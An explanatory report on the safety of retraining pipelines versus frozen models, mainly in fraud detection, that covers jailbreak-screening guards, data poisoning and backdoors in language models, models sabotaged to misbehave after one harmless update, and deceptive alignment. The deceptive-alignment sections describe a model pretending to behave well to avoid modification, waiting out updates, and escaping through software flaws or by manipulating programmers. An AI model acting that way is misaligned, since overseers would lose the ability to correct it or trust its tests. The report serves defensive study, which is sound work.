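*Rapid Response* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot produce something its developers want it to refuse. Developers can look for new jailbreaks and react quickly, rather than trying to build a model that resists all of them. They start from a few examples of a new attack, generate many similar ones, and train a separate guard model on them to screen what users write. In tests, this made the attacks succeed substantially less often, including variants unlike the examples, but the guard refused modestly more harmless requests. The chatbot's weights stay the same, and developers can test each new guard before using it. As with fraud, developers can only respond after somebody notices the attack.

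### Adapting through the prompt

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested in-context adaptation on payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Their system gives a frozen language model the current payment, the user's recent payments, and a summary of how quickly the user has been paying and retrying. The model returns a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5.

They compared it with CatBoost, a decision-tree model similar to XGBoost, on nine weeks of payments. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds. The table gives results for the best of the three language models, as differences from a CatBoost model that they trained once. The column on high-value fraud covers 55 separate cases chosen by size.

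| System | Recall on the attack | Recall on high-value fraud | Share of all payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, retrained periodically | +9.2 points | −3.7 points | 5.0% |
| Frozen language model with payment history | +38.4 points | −16.4 points | 6.0% |
| The same, with weekly tested rules | +41.7 points | +10.9 points | 6.1% |

The frozen language model caught about 79 more of the 206 frauds than the frozen CatBoost model, while retraining CatBoost caught only about 19 more. The attack was too short for retraining, since systems in the test received labels only after two weeks. Without the payment history, the language model did worse than CatBoost overall, so most of its ability came from comparing each payment with the same user's earlier payments.

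This is the clearest evidence that in-context adaptation can cover the gap before a retrain, but it comes from one attack. Tan and colleagues also left out most genuine payments, so fraud made up 5% of the sample. On the full stream, a larger share of the blocked payments would be false alarms. The language model takes about 1.4 seconds per payment, compared with under 0.1 seconds for CatBoost, so the researchers intend it only for doubtful payments that a faster system forwards to it.

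The model keeps nothing from a payment after scoring it, so longer-lasting adaptation requires a memory. Tan and colleagues had language models write themselves weekly notes about their past mistakes. With the notes, three models blocked 41%, 32% and 15% of all payments, up from 9%, 5% and 6%. They caught more fraud but refused more payments than any shop could accept.

The weekly tested rules in the table are a stricter kind of memory. A language model proposes conditions, such as an amount range combined with one or two other signs, and an ordinary program tests them on past payments whose outcomes are known. The program adds a rule that blocks more payments only if a pessimistic estimate of the rule's precision is above a threshold. With a threshold of 30%, a rule that would have blocked ten payments, six of them fraudulent, passes because its precision is 60% and its pessimistic estimate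 is about 35%. A rule with three frauds out of five has the same precision but fails because its pessimistic estimate is only 27%. The rules can change decisions only for borderline scores, by blocking some payments at level 3 or releasing some at level 4.

These rules stay fixed for a week at a time, so the system is a small retraining pipeline that updates rules instead of weights. Free-form notes, by contrast, can change how the model treats any payment, and nobody tests them before they take effect.

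It is less clear whether the language model is a fixed heuristic. Its weights are constant, but it is hard to rule out an internal search in a network that can take on a new task from a description. In this system, the model makes one quick judgement per payment and can take no other action, which limits the harm a hidden search could do.

Agents that carry out long tasks rely on memory much more heavily. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* surveys the methods in use. Coding agents load a file of instructions at the start of each session, chatbots keep summaries of past conversations, and agents that run out of space in their prompt condense hours of work into a few pages. All of this is stored outside the weights, so developers can read and delete it.

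The same survey describes experimental designs that store memories in the weights. One, Titans, has a memory module that makes small changes to its own weights when it receives unexpected input. The largest version had 760 million weights, far fewer than leading language models. Separate weights for each user are also expensive to run, because companies save money by answering many users' requests together with one shared model. The survey expects such methods to appear first where a company can compute the updates offline and share them among many users, in which case the updates would again be released through a pipeline.

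## Can the retraining data be corrupted by attackers or by the model itself?

A model that is never retrained keeps the same weights whatever attackers send it, but retraining removes that protection. If a bank retrains its model on last month's payments, a fraud gang can make payments purely to change the next version. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The model can also distort its own training data, because its decisions affect which payments people make next.

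### Outsiders in the training set

Attackers can poison the data even when every label is correct. A gang could open accounts and make real donations from them. Nobody would dispute these, so the bank would correctly label them genuine. But if the donations share an unusual feature with fraudulent payments the gang plans to make later, the next version of the model may learn to treat that feature as a sign that a payment is genuine.

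Malware-detection teams are more exposed, because part of their training data comes from shared platforms where anyone can upload files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) models a team that uses a drift detector to find the files least like its training data. Analysts check those files, and the team adds the most unusual ones to the next training set. In most of the experiments, analysts could check 500 files, while one test month contained 6,212.

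The researchers assume that the team labels every file correctly but can't notice small changes planted in a harmless file. An outsider can therefore get chosen material into the training set without causing a file to be mislabeled. Since the team trains on the most unusual files, an unusual upload is also more likely to be included.

### A limit that moves a little each week

Regular retraining also lets attackers avoid detection by working gradually. Suppose a bank flags any charity whose number of small donations rises by more than 20% in a week, and updates its baseline every week. A gang that tests stolen cards by making small donations can raise the number by 15% a week without triggering the rule, and after ten weeks the charity receives four times as many as at the start. If the bank had kept the first week's baseline, it would have flagged the charity in the second week, when the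 number was 32% higher.

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this kind of attack on a detector that monitored traffic between the 12 hubs of Abilene, an American research network. The detector learned normal traffic patterns from one week of data and flagged large departures from them in the next. The attacker wanted the detector to miss a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic that overwhelms its target. The attacker sent extra traffic beforehand, which made the detector treat large swings as normal.

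*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had reported the same group's first figures a year earlier. The detector normally missed 4% of attacks. It missed 24% after the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% for one week, and 50% after the attacker increased traffic by only 5% a week for three weeks. Before each retraining, the operator removed everything the detector flagged, but the gradual increases were too small to flag. They stayed in the training data, so each new version tolerated more than the last.

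The researchers had to simulate traffic for the gradual attack, because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector was unreliable even without an attacker. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how well the attack works. But changing traffic is a problem for any pipeline, because ordinary drift and slow poisoning can look the same in the data, as they would if the charity in the example had simply become popular.

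Some detectors resist poisoning better than others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural networks monitoring industrial control systems were fairly robust to it, even though they kept training on new data.

### Poison that needs clean data

A small amount of poisoned data often keeps its effect even among millions of ordinary examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data was used. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

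Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In one test, they used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They gave it 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all wrongly labelled as 7. They then added the patch to pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the poisoned data had never included, and the network read 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network read at most 0.3% of the same digits as 7 when they had no patch, so an ordinary test would have found almost nothing wrong.

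In the poisoned pictures, a low digit and a patch always appear together, so either could explain the label 7. The extra clean pictures strengthen the backdoor because they show low digits without the patch and without the label 7, which leaves the patch as the explanation. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead did not strengthen the backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for L, the share of the poisoned behavior that the model learns:

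L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q·n<sub>c</sub>))

Here n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples, n<sub>c</sub> is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. In an experiment with these numbers of examples, a language model went from never answering in German, the planted behavior, to doing so in 72% of its replies to prompts with the trigger.

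The same thing happened with a more worrying behavior. The researchers trained a model on examples of gaming a task's scoring rules, along with an instruction asking for it. When unrelated questions came with that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful intentions or values, up from 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth of the training examples were of this kind and the rest were clean. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at about 4.5%.

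In a retraining pipeline, then, a batch of data that passes its tests in May can become harmful in June, after ordinary data is added to it. The team therefore has to test the model trained on the combined data, and even that test may miss an unknown trigger. The evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, all trained on poisoned data that the researchers made. Larger models may behave differently, and nobody has tried this on a fraud filter.

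Screening each example for harmful content can also fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a monitor like those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

### When the model changes its own data

A model can distort its successor's training data without an attacker. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. After enough retraining, the model predicts 12%, and 12% default. The predictions appear accurate, although the higher interest rates caused half of the defaults.

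*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such effects. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Fraud detection is one of its examples, because fraudsters adapt to the system in use. Blocking a payment also prevents the system from ever getting a label for whether it was fraudulent. A fraud filter causes these changes as a side effect, unlike a model that training rewards for shifting its own data.

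Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that appears while a model with weights θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on a case z. Retraining picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous version produced:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub> [ℓ(z; θ)]

A stable point is a model θ<sub>PS</sub> that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it brings about:

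θ<sub>PS</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> [ℓ(z; θ)]

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how strongly the world responds to a change in the model. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. γ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change. Each retrain multiplies the gap between the current model and the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if that factor is below one, the gap shrinks toward zero with repeated retraining. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

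The charity trick shows both outcomes with one variable. Let θ be the risk the model assigns to small donations. When θ is zero, the bank lets them all through and 20% are fraudulent. As θ rises, the bank checks more donations and the gang moves elsewhere, so the real share of fraud falls to 20% − εθ, or to zero if that is negative. If the loss is the squared error (y − θ)², the best θ is the share of fraud in the latest data. Both γ and β are 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

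| Version | Weak response (ε = 0.5) | Strong response (ε = 1.5) | Strong response, training on data from the last two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 13.8% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 13.1% | 0% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0% | 8.2% |

With a weak response, the score settles at 13.3%, which is also the real share of fraud. With a strong response, it swings between 20% and zero forever. The bank is suspicious of donations when all of them are honest and lets them through when a fifth are fraudulent. A stable score of 8% exists, but retraining moves the score away from it, and retraining more often only speeds up the swings.

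*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on data from the last two deployed versions, instead of only the latest, guarantees convergence in more cases. In the last column, which uses this method, the swings shrink and the score approaches 8%. The method also makes the pipeline slower to adapt. If a new trick raises the share of fraud from zero to 20%, the first retrain scores it at only 10% and the second at 20%.

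Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of credit lines they had open. The lender's model settled within a few rounds of retraining when the features were hard to alter, but never settled when they were easy to alter.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In the weak-response example, a fixed score of 22.5% would do better than the stable 13.3%, cutting the share of fraud to 8.75% and the average squared error from 0.116 to 0.099. Exaggerating the risk deters the gang, but the next retrain would undo this by lowering the score to 8.75%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the best model is usually much harder to find, because developers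 have to know how the data would change in response to models they haven't released.

The basic theory also assumes that responses to each model don't depend on earlier models. Fraud gangs remember what worked before, so a fraud team can't rely on the convergence guarantee, but it can still watch for scores that swing back and forth between releases.

### What the defenses cost

In the earlier example, the bank needed eight days to label cases of the charity trick, notice the pattern, and train, test and release a fix. Most defenses against corrupted data add to that delay.

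One defense is to keep a trusted test set that outsiders can't easily influence, such as frauds that cardholders confirmed by phone, and to release a new version only if it does well on that set. With 100 confirmed frauds and a normal recall of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so a ten-point fall should stand out. The test frauds should be newer than the training data, and a bank that confirms about 35 a day needs three days to collect 100. An old test set avoids that wait, but it only shows whether the model still catches older kinds of fraud.

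The bank can also limit how much any one source contributes. Suppose it refuses payments more than $100 above the average of those it recently accepted, and honest payments average $20. A gang that supplies a share v of the accepted payments, each as large as the rule allows, can raise the average by at most $100 × v/(1 − v). With 5% of the payments, it can raise the average to about $25, and with half of them, to $120. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on poisoning for detectors that compare new data with an average of past data.

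Such a limit also slows learning from honest evidence. If the bank needs 50 confirmed cases from one charity to learn the charity trick, and no shop may contribute more than ten examples a night, learning takes five nights instead of one. The limit fails if attackers can easily create new sources, as they can with accounts on a file-sharing platform.

Rubinstein and colleagues took a related approach, replacing averages with statistics that a few extreme values can't move. If nine payments are $20 and one is $520, the average is $70 but the median is still $20. Poisoning had little effect on their revised detector, and without poisoning it performed about as well as the original. But a real change also doesn't show up in the median until about half the data reflects it.

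Another defense is to quarantine new data, which gives complaints and investigators time to expose planted examples. A two-week quarantine would still be too short to catch an attack that builds up over three weeks.

The table adds these delays to the eight-day lag, assuming that each step starts after the previous one ends and that an attack does the same amount of harm every day.

| Defense | Update lag | Harm done before the fix, ten-day fraud ring | Harm done before the fix, 90-day malware family |
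|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 80% | 9% |
| Fresh trusted test set | 11 days | 100% | 12% |
| Limit on each source | 12 days | 100% | 13% |
| Two-week quarantine | 22 days | 100% | 24% |
| All three | 29 days | 100% | 32% |

The pipeline is still useful against a long attack, even with all three defenses in place. But any one of them delays retraining too long to help against the ten-day ring, so the bank has to rely on rules and extra checks.

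Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify the data's source before mixing it, a defense that might add less delay. In their German experiment, removing the trigger from the training data eliminated the backdoor in all nine settings they tried. They haven't tested the idea as a defense, though, and a fraud model may need some of those features, such as the merchant's identity.

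Rollback adds no delay until the team needs it. But if the poisoning began three weeks ago, yesterday's version is poisoned too. The bank has to restore a version from before the attack, which also loses three weeks of learning about other frauds. It can then retrain on the later data without the suspect examples, if it recorded where each one came from. Until the retraining finishes, any fraud method that first appeared in those three weeks may work again.

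A bank can save time by holding back only undisputed payments from retraining, as it can when waiting for labels to settle. This works because a gang that wants the model to accept certain payments has to plant examples that the bank will label genuine. Investigators' findings can go straight into a separate model, like the one that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained. But attackers may also want the model to refuse honest payments. A charity's enemies could donate with their own cards and then report the donations as fraud. If the bank trusted every fraud report immediately, the next version of the model might start blocking the charity's real donors.

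## Is a chain of retrained models as safe as one frozen model?

Defenses against corrupted data make a bad retrain less likely, but they can't show that the new version is safe. A bank that retrains its model every night has to correctly judge the safety of 365 models a year, compared with one if it kept the same model frozen.

### Testing the model that people use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights don't change after the evaluation, people use the model that the evaluators tested, and the results hold until the next release. Each night's fraud model also stays fixed after its evaluation, so its results hold until the next night's release.

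Freezing also makes versions easy to compare. Engineers can run Monday's and Tuesday's models on the same 100,000 payments. If the two disagree about 300, investigators can review all 300 to see what the retrain changed. If Tuesday's model turns out badly, the team can go back to Monday's.

The Oxford note contrasts this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware. Some users then object to refusals, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the updates favor whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will refuse less and less often, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use.

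Such changes are hard to reverse, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a network's weights. The same weights hold the model's safety training, so new learning can overwrite it. Constant testing would help only partly, because a model that learns from everything it encounters will learn from the tests too.

Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a fixed base model. Each version in a retraining pipeline is fixed, so the techniques still work, but the team has to apply them again for every release.

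*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), part of a series on the forum LessWrong, describes how developers today choose the training data, add safety training and then run tests, so no learning follows the safety work. A model that learns in use, however, keeps learning afterwards, from data that nobody selected with safety in mind. The post compares this to people at work, who may become less honest about their time if their employer rewards billable hours. Data filters also become less effective, because an attacker can present harmful examples one at a time, and these are harder to spot than a whole dataset passing through a filter.

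A retraining pipeline lets developers correct and check the model before every release, provided that the safety training and tests come after the new data. The LessWrong post suggests that companies might keep a continually learning model in-house and release snapshots of it as fast as they can test them, which amounts to a retraining pipeline. According to the post, learning in use is much less risky when the updates are limited in size and stored as readable text, like the weekly fraud rules that Tan and colleagues tested. The post also acknowledges that learning in use could let developers correct a model soon after it misbehaves in a new situation.

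### More releases, more chances to miss a fault

Tests miss some faults, so the chance of using a faulty model grows with the number of releases. Suppose one new version in 100 has a serious fault and the tests catch nine faults in ten. About one release in 1,000 then has a serious fault. A bank that releases one model and keeps it for a year has a 0.1% chance of using a faulty model. A bank that releases a new model every night has a 31% chance of using a faulty one at least once that year, if the faults are independent.

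The difference matters less for harm that builds up over time. A fault in the frozen model lasts all year, while the other bank replaces a faulty model the next night, so on average each bank uses a faulty model for about nine hours a year. Nightly releases are no worse if a faulty model does damage at a steady rate, but they are about 300 times worse if a single day is enough for a disaster, as it could be with an agent that has access to a company's servers.

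This calculation assumes that the next retrain removes the fault. A fault from poisoned data or the training method would probably return every night. Nightly tests are also likely to be weaker than those before a major release, when experts can spend weeks trying to get dangerous information out of a model. A team that releases every night has to rely on automated tests.

Quality can also slip if the team compares each version only with the one before. If it accepts any version whose recall is at most half a point below its predecessor's, recall can fall by ten points over 20 releases without any rejection. For models that learn in use, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far they may move from the state that evaluators tested, and evaluating them again whenever they exceed that limit. A pipeline can do the same by comparing each new version with a fixed, thoroughly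 tested one.

### One harmless training step

Even a small update on harmless data can justify repeating every test. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built language models that pass standard safety tests but misbehave after a single training step on harmless data.

A tiny model shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. One copy has weights 1 and 1, and a second has weights 10 and 0.1. Both copies return the input unchanged, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. Each copy then takes one training step on an example with input 1 and correct answer 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The adjustment to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the first copy's weights both become 1.01, while the second copy's become 10.001 and 0.2. Given the input 1, the first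 copy now answers 1.02 and the second answers 2.00.

Bakman and colleagues prove a general version of this for neural networks. Someone who can choose a network's weights can leave all its present answers unchanged and still make it give a chosen forbidden answer after one training step on a chosen dataset. A layer h neurons wide can hide up to h − 1 such answers, so larger networks can hide more.

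The researchers trained two small language models to behave well with their current weights but badly after one more training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The table shows how one of the models, based on Llama-3.2-3B, behaved after a single step on different data.

| Data for the single step | Harmful requests handled safely | Trivia questions answered correctly | Score on private facts it should have forgotten |
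|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Math problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

An ordinary Llama model barely changed after any of these steps. Bakman and colleagues made the fragile models through deliberate sabotage, and they don't claim that normal training produces them. They think milder forms of this fragility, such as misbehavior after many harmless updates, might arise naturally.

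A pipeline that tests each version after its last training step would have caught the failures in the table, whereas a model that learns in use would have started misbehaving before anyone tested the change. But a pipeline loses this advantage if the team skips tests after small updates, or retrains on the test data before release without testing the result.

A company that buys a model and plans to retrain it can first retrain a copy and test that. Bakman and colleagues recommend checking the model's behavior after an update, or inspecting its weights and the update method, instead of relying on its current answers. The trial update needs realistic data, since one that used math problems would have revealed almost no problems with the model's behavior.

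Retraining can also hide a fault it was meant to remove. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that were first trained on insecure code, which can make a model misaligned in general, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models passed the standard tests for this kind of misalignment but still gave misaligned answers to prompts containing code-related cues. A team that corrects a failure by retraining should therefore repeat its tests in the kind of situation where the failure first appeared.

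### Keeping the version that scores best

Many teams train several candidates and keep the best one. Suppose a bank tries two fraud models for a month, one in each of two similar cities. Each city has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 travel a lot. Both models misjudge 1% of ordinary customers and 10% of travelers. The first model misjudges 19 customers, or 1.9%. The second asks travelers for so many extra checks that half of them leave the bank, so it misjudges 14 of the remaining 950, or 1.5%. If the bank keeps the model with the lower error rate, it will choose the one that drove customers away.

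Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how selection can reward a model for changing its own future data. In one test, a model chooses whether to cooperate in each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the training to count only the current round, so the model should learn not to cooperate. With ordinary training, it almost always learned this.

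They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the models often learned to cooperate, even though each copy's own training still ignored the next round. Copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it kept them. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands in for any behavior that raises a model's score by changing what the model encounters later.

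Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate without an outer loop in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point the researchers had arranged.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where showing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only in models with accuracy above 60%, so better models may be more prone to the problem.

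The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating the copies through different environments, so that the benefits of one copy's actions went to another. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site. They think the method doesn't suit that simulation because the audiences become different over time, so the best behavior differs between them.

A bank can avoid this by comparing its candidate models in shadow mode, where none of them can drive customers away. But fraudsters don't respond to a model that makes no decisions, so the bank also needs results from live use, and choosing between models on those results brings the problem back. The simulations were very small, and it is an open question how often this happens in real pipelines.

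### Behaving well to avoid being changed

A learned optimizer whose objective differs from the one its developers intended might behave well only because they would otherwise change it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and list three conditions for it. The model's objective must extend beyond the next update. The model must represent that training selects for certain behavior, and roughly what that behavior is. It must also predict that the threat of modification will eventually end. A fraud classifier that only converts payments into scores meets none of these conditions, so the concern applies to more capable agents.

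Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent on a grid of nine squares. The developers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It runs five times, and the developers update it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in either of those runs, the update corrects its objective, and it goes to A from then on. The agent therefore reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it pretends to share their objective by going to A in the first two runs.

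Retraining changes this result, although Hubinger and colleagues don't work out this case. If the developers update the agent after every run, it gets only one visit to B, whenever it goes. Pretending for two runs therefore gains it nothing over going to B immediately. In general, if there are n runs and the last update comes after run k, an agent that waits for the updates to end gets n − k visits. Pretending benefits the agent because of the long period after the final update, and a pipeline that never stops retraining has no such period.

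The same holds for an agent that can't tell which run it is in and goes to B with probability p each time. With updates after the first two runs only, the expected number of visits is

p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²

The expected number is largest at p = 5/9, or about 56%, though Hubinger and colleagues give the best value as about 61%. Such an agent would go to A often enough to look partly reliable. With an update after every run, the expected number is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>5</sup>, which is largest when p is 1, so the agent would go to B on the first run and the developers would find the problem immediately.

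The two agents tie at one each only if all visits are worth the same. If a visit in the fourth run were worth ten times as much as the others, an agent that waited for it would get ten and an agent that went to B at the start would get one, however often the developers updated it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptive model to look for rare and unusually good opportunities like this.

A retraining pipeline doesn't update its model after every decision. Only models that behave well in tests get released, and each may then make thousands of decisions before the next version replaces it. Testing frozen versions therefore brings back some of the reward for pretending to behave well, because a model that passes can misbehave until the next release. More frequent releases shorten this period but leave less time for tests.

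Updates correct only the behavior that developers notice, and even then may correct the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an update after a failure could improve the model's planning until it makes no detectable mistakes, without changing its objective.

They also point out that a model may find other ways to end the threat of modification, such as exploiting flaws in the software it runs on or manipulating its programmers. A model that expects such an opportunity has a reason to behave well until then, even if the retraining never stops. It could also behave well because it wrongly predicts that the retraining will stop. This is a strong reason to keep a deployed agent away from the pipeline's code, labels and release controls. The argument is theoretical, but this security measure takes little effort.

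### Updates that regulators approve in advance

Regulators have to decide which updates need a new review. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to check that they meet its requirements. The bank's fraud filter would probably not need one, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

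Article 43(4) also covers systems that keep learning in use. Their changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act therefore separates planned changes from unplanned ones, and a provider could get approval for either learning in use or a retraining pipeline. Without this provision, each release that affected compliance could have to wait for a new assessment, which would lengthen the pipeline's update lag by the time the assessment took.

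CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, finds the line hard to draw in practice. Its example is a hiring tool that a company regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but retraining may change how accurate the tool is for different demographic groups. Much depends on the first assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe their future updates broadly.

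CERRE also describes how an update that is safe by itself can cause problems in another system. A hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another, from a different vendor, to raise an alarm when a patient gets worse on the ward. The second system bases its alarm thresholds on the first system's risk scores. If the first vendor retrains its model to be more accurate for elderly patients, the scores change, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has modified the alarm system. A bank would have the same problem if a new fraud model gave lower scores and the bank kept its old rule for blocking payments above 0.8.

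These requirements don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management. In June, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

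The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. For these models, a report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, discusses how to measure whether a modified model has become a new one. One option is to compare its capabilities and individual answers with the original's, as a bank can compare Monday's fraud model with Tuesday's. The other is to use indirect measures based on how the developers altered the model.

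The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approves changes in advance for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists what the plan should contain: the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form in August 2025.

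Suppose a company sells software that finds tumors in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every three months on scans from the same types of machine, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumors in a test set. A version that also reads patients' medical records would probably need a new application, since the plan didn't mention them.

The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows its plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission.

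A plan can specify how a team will retrain and test its model, but not what the new data will contain. Such a plan suits medical devices better than fraud detection, because fraudsters deliberately change their behavior to evade the model. A fraud team might need a new input within days, such as a count of small payments to each charity, but it would have had to foresee that need when it wrote the plan.

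RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on these plans for medical devices in general.
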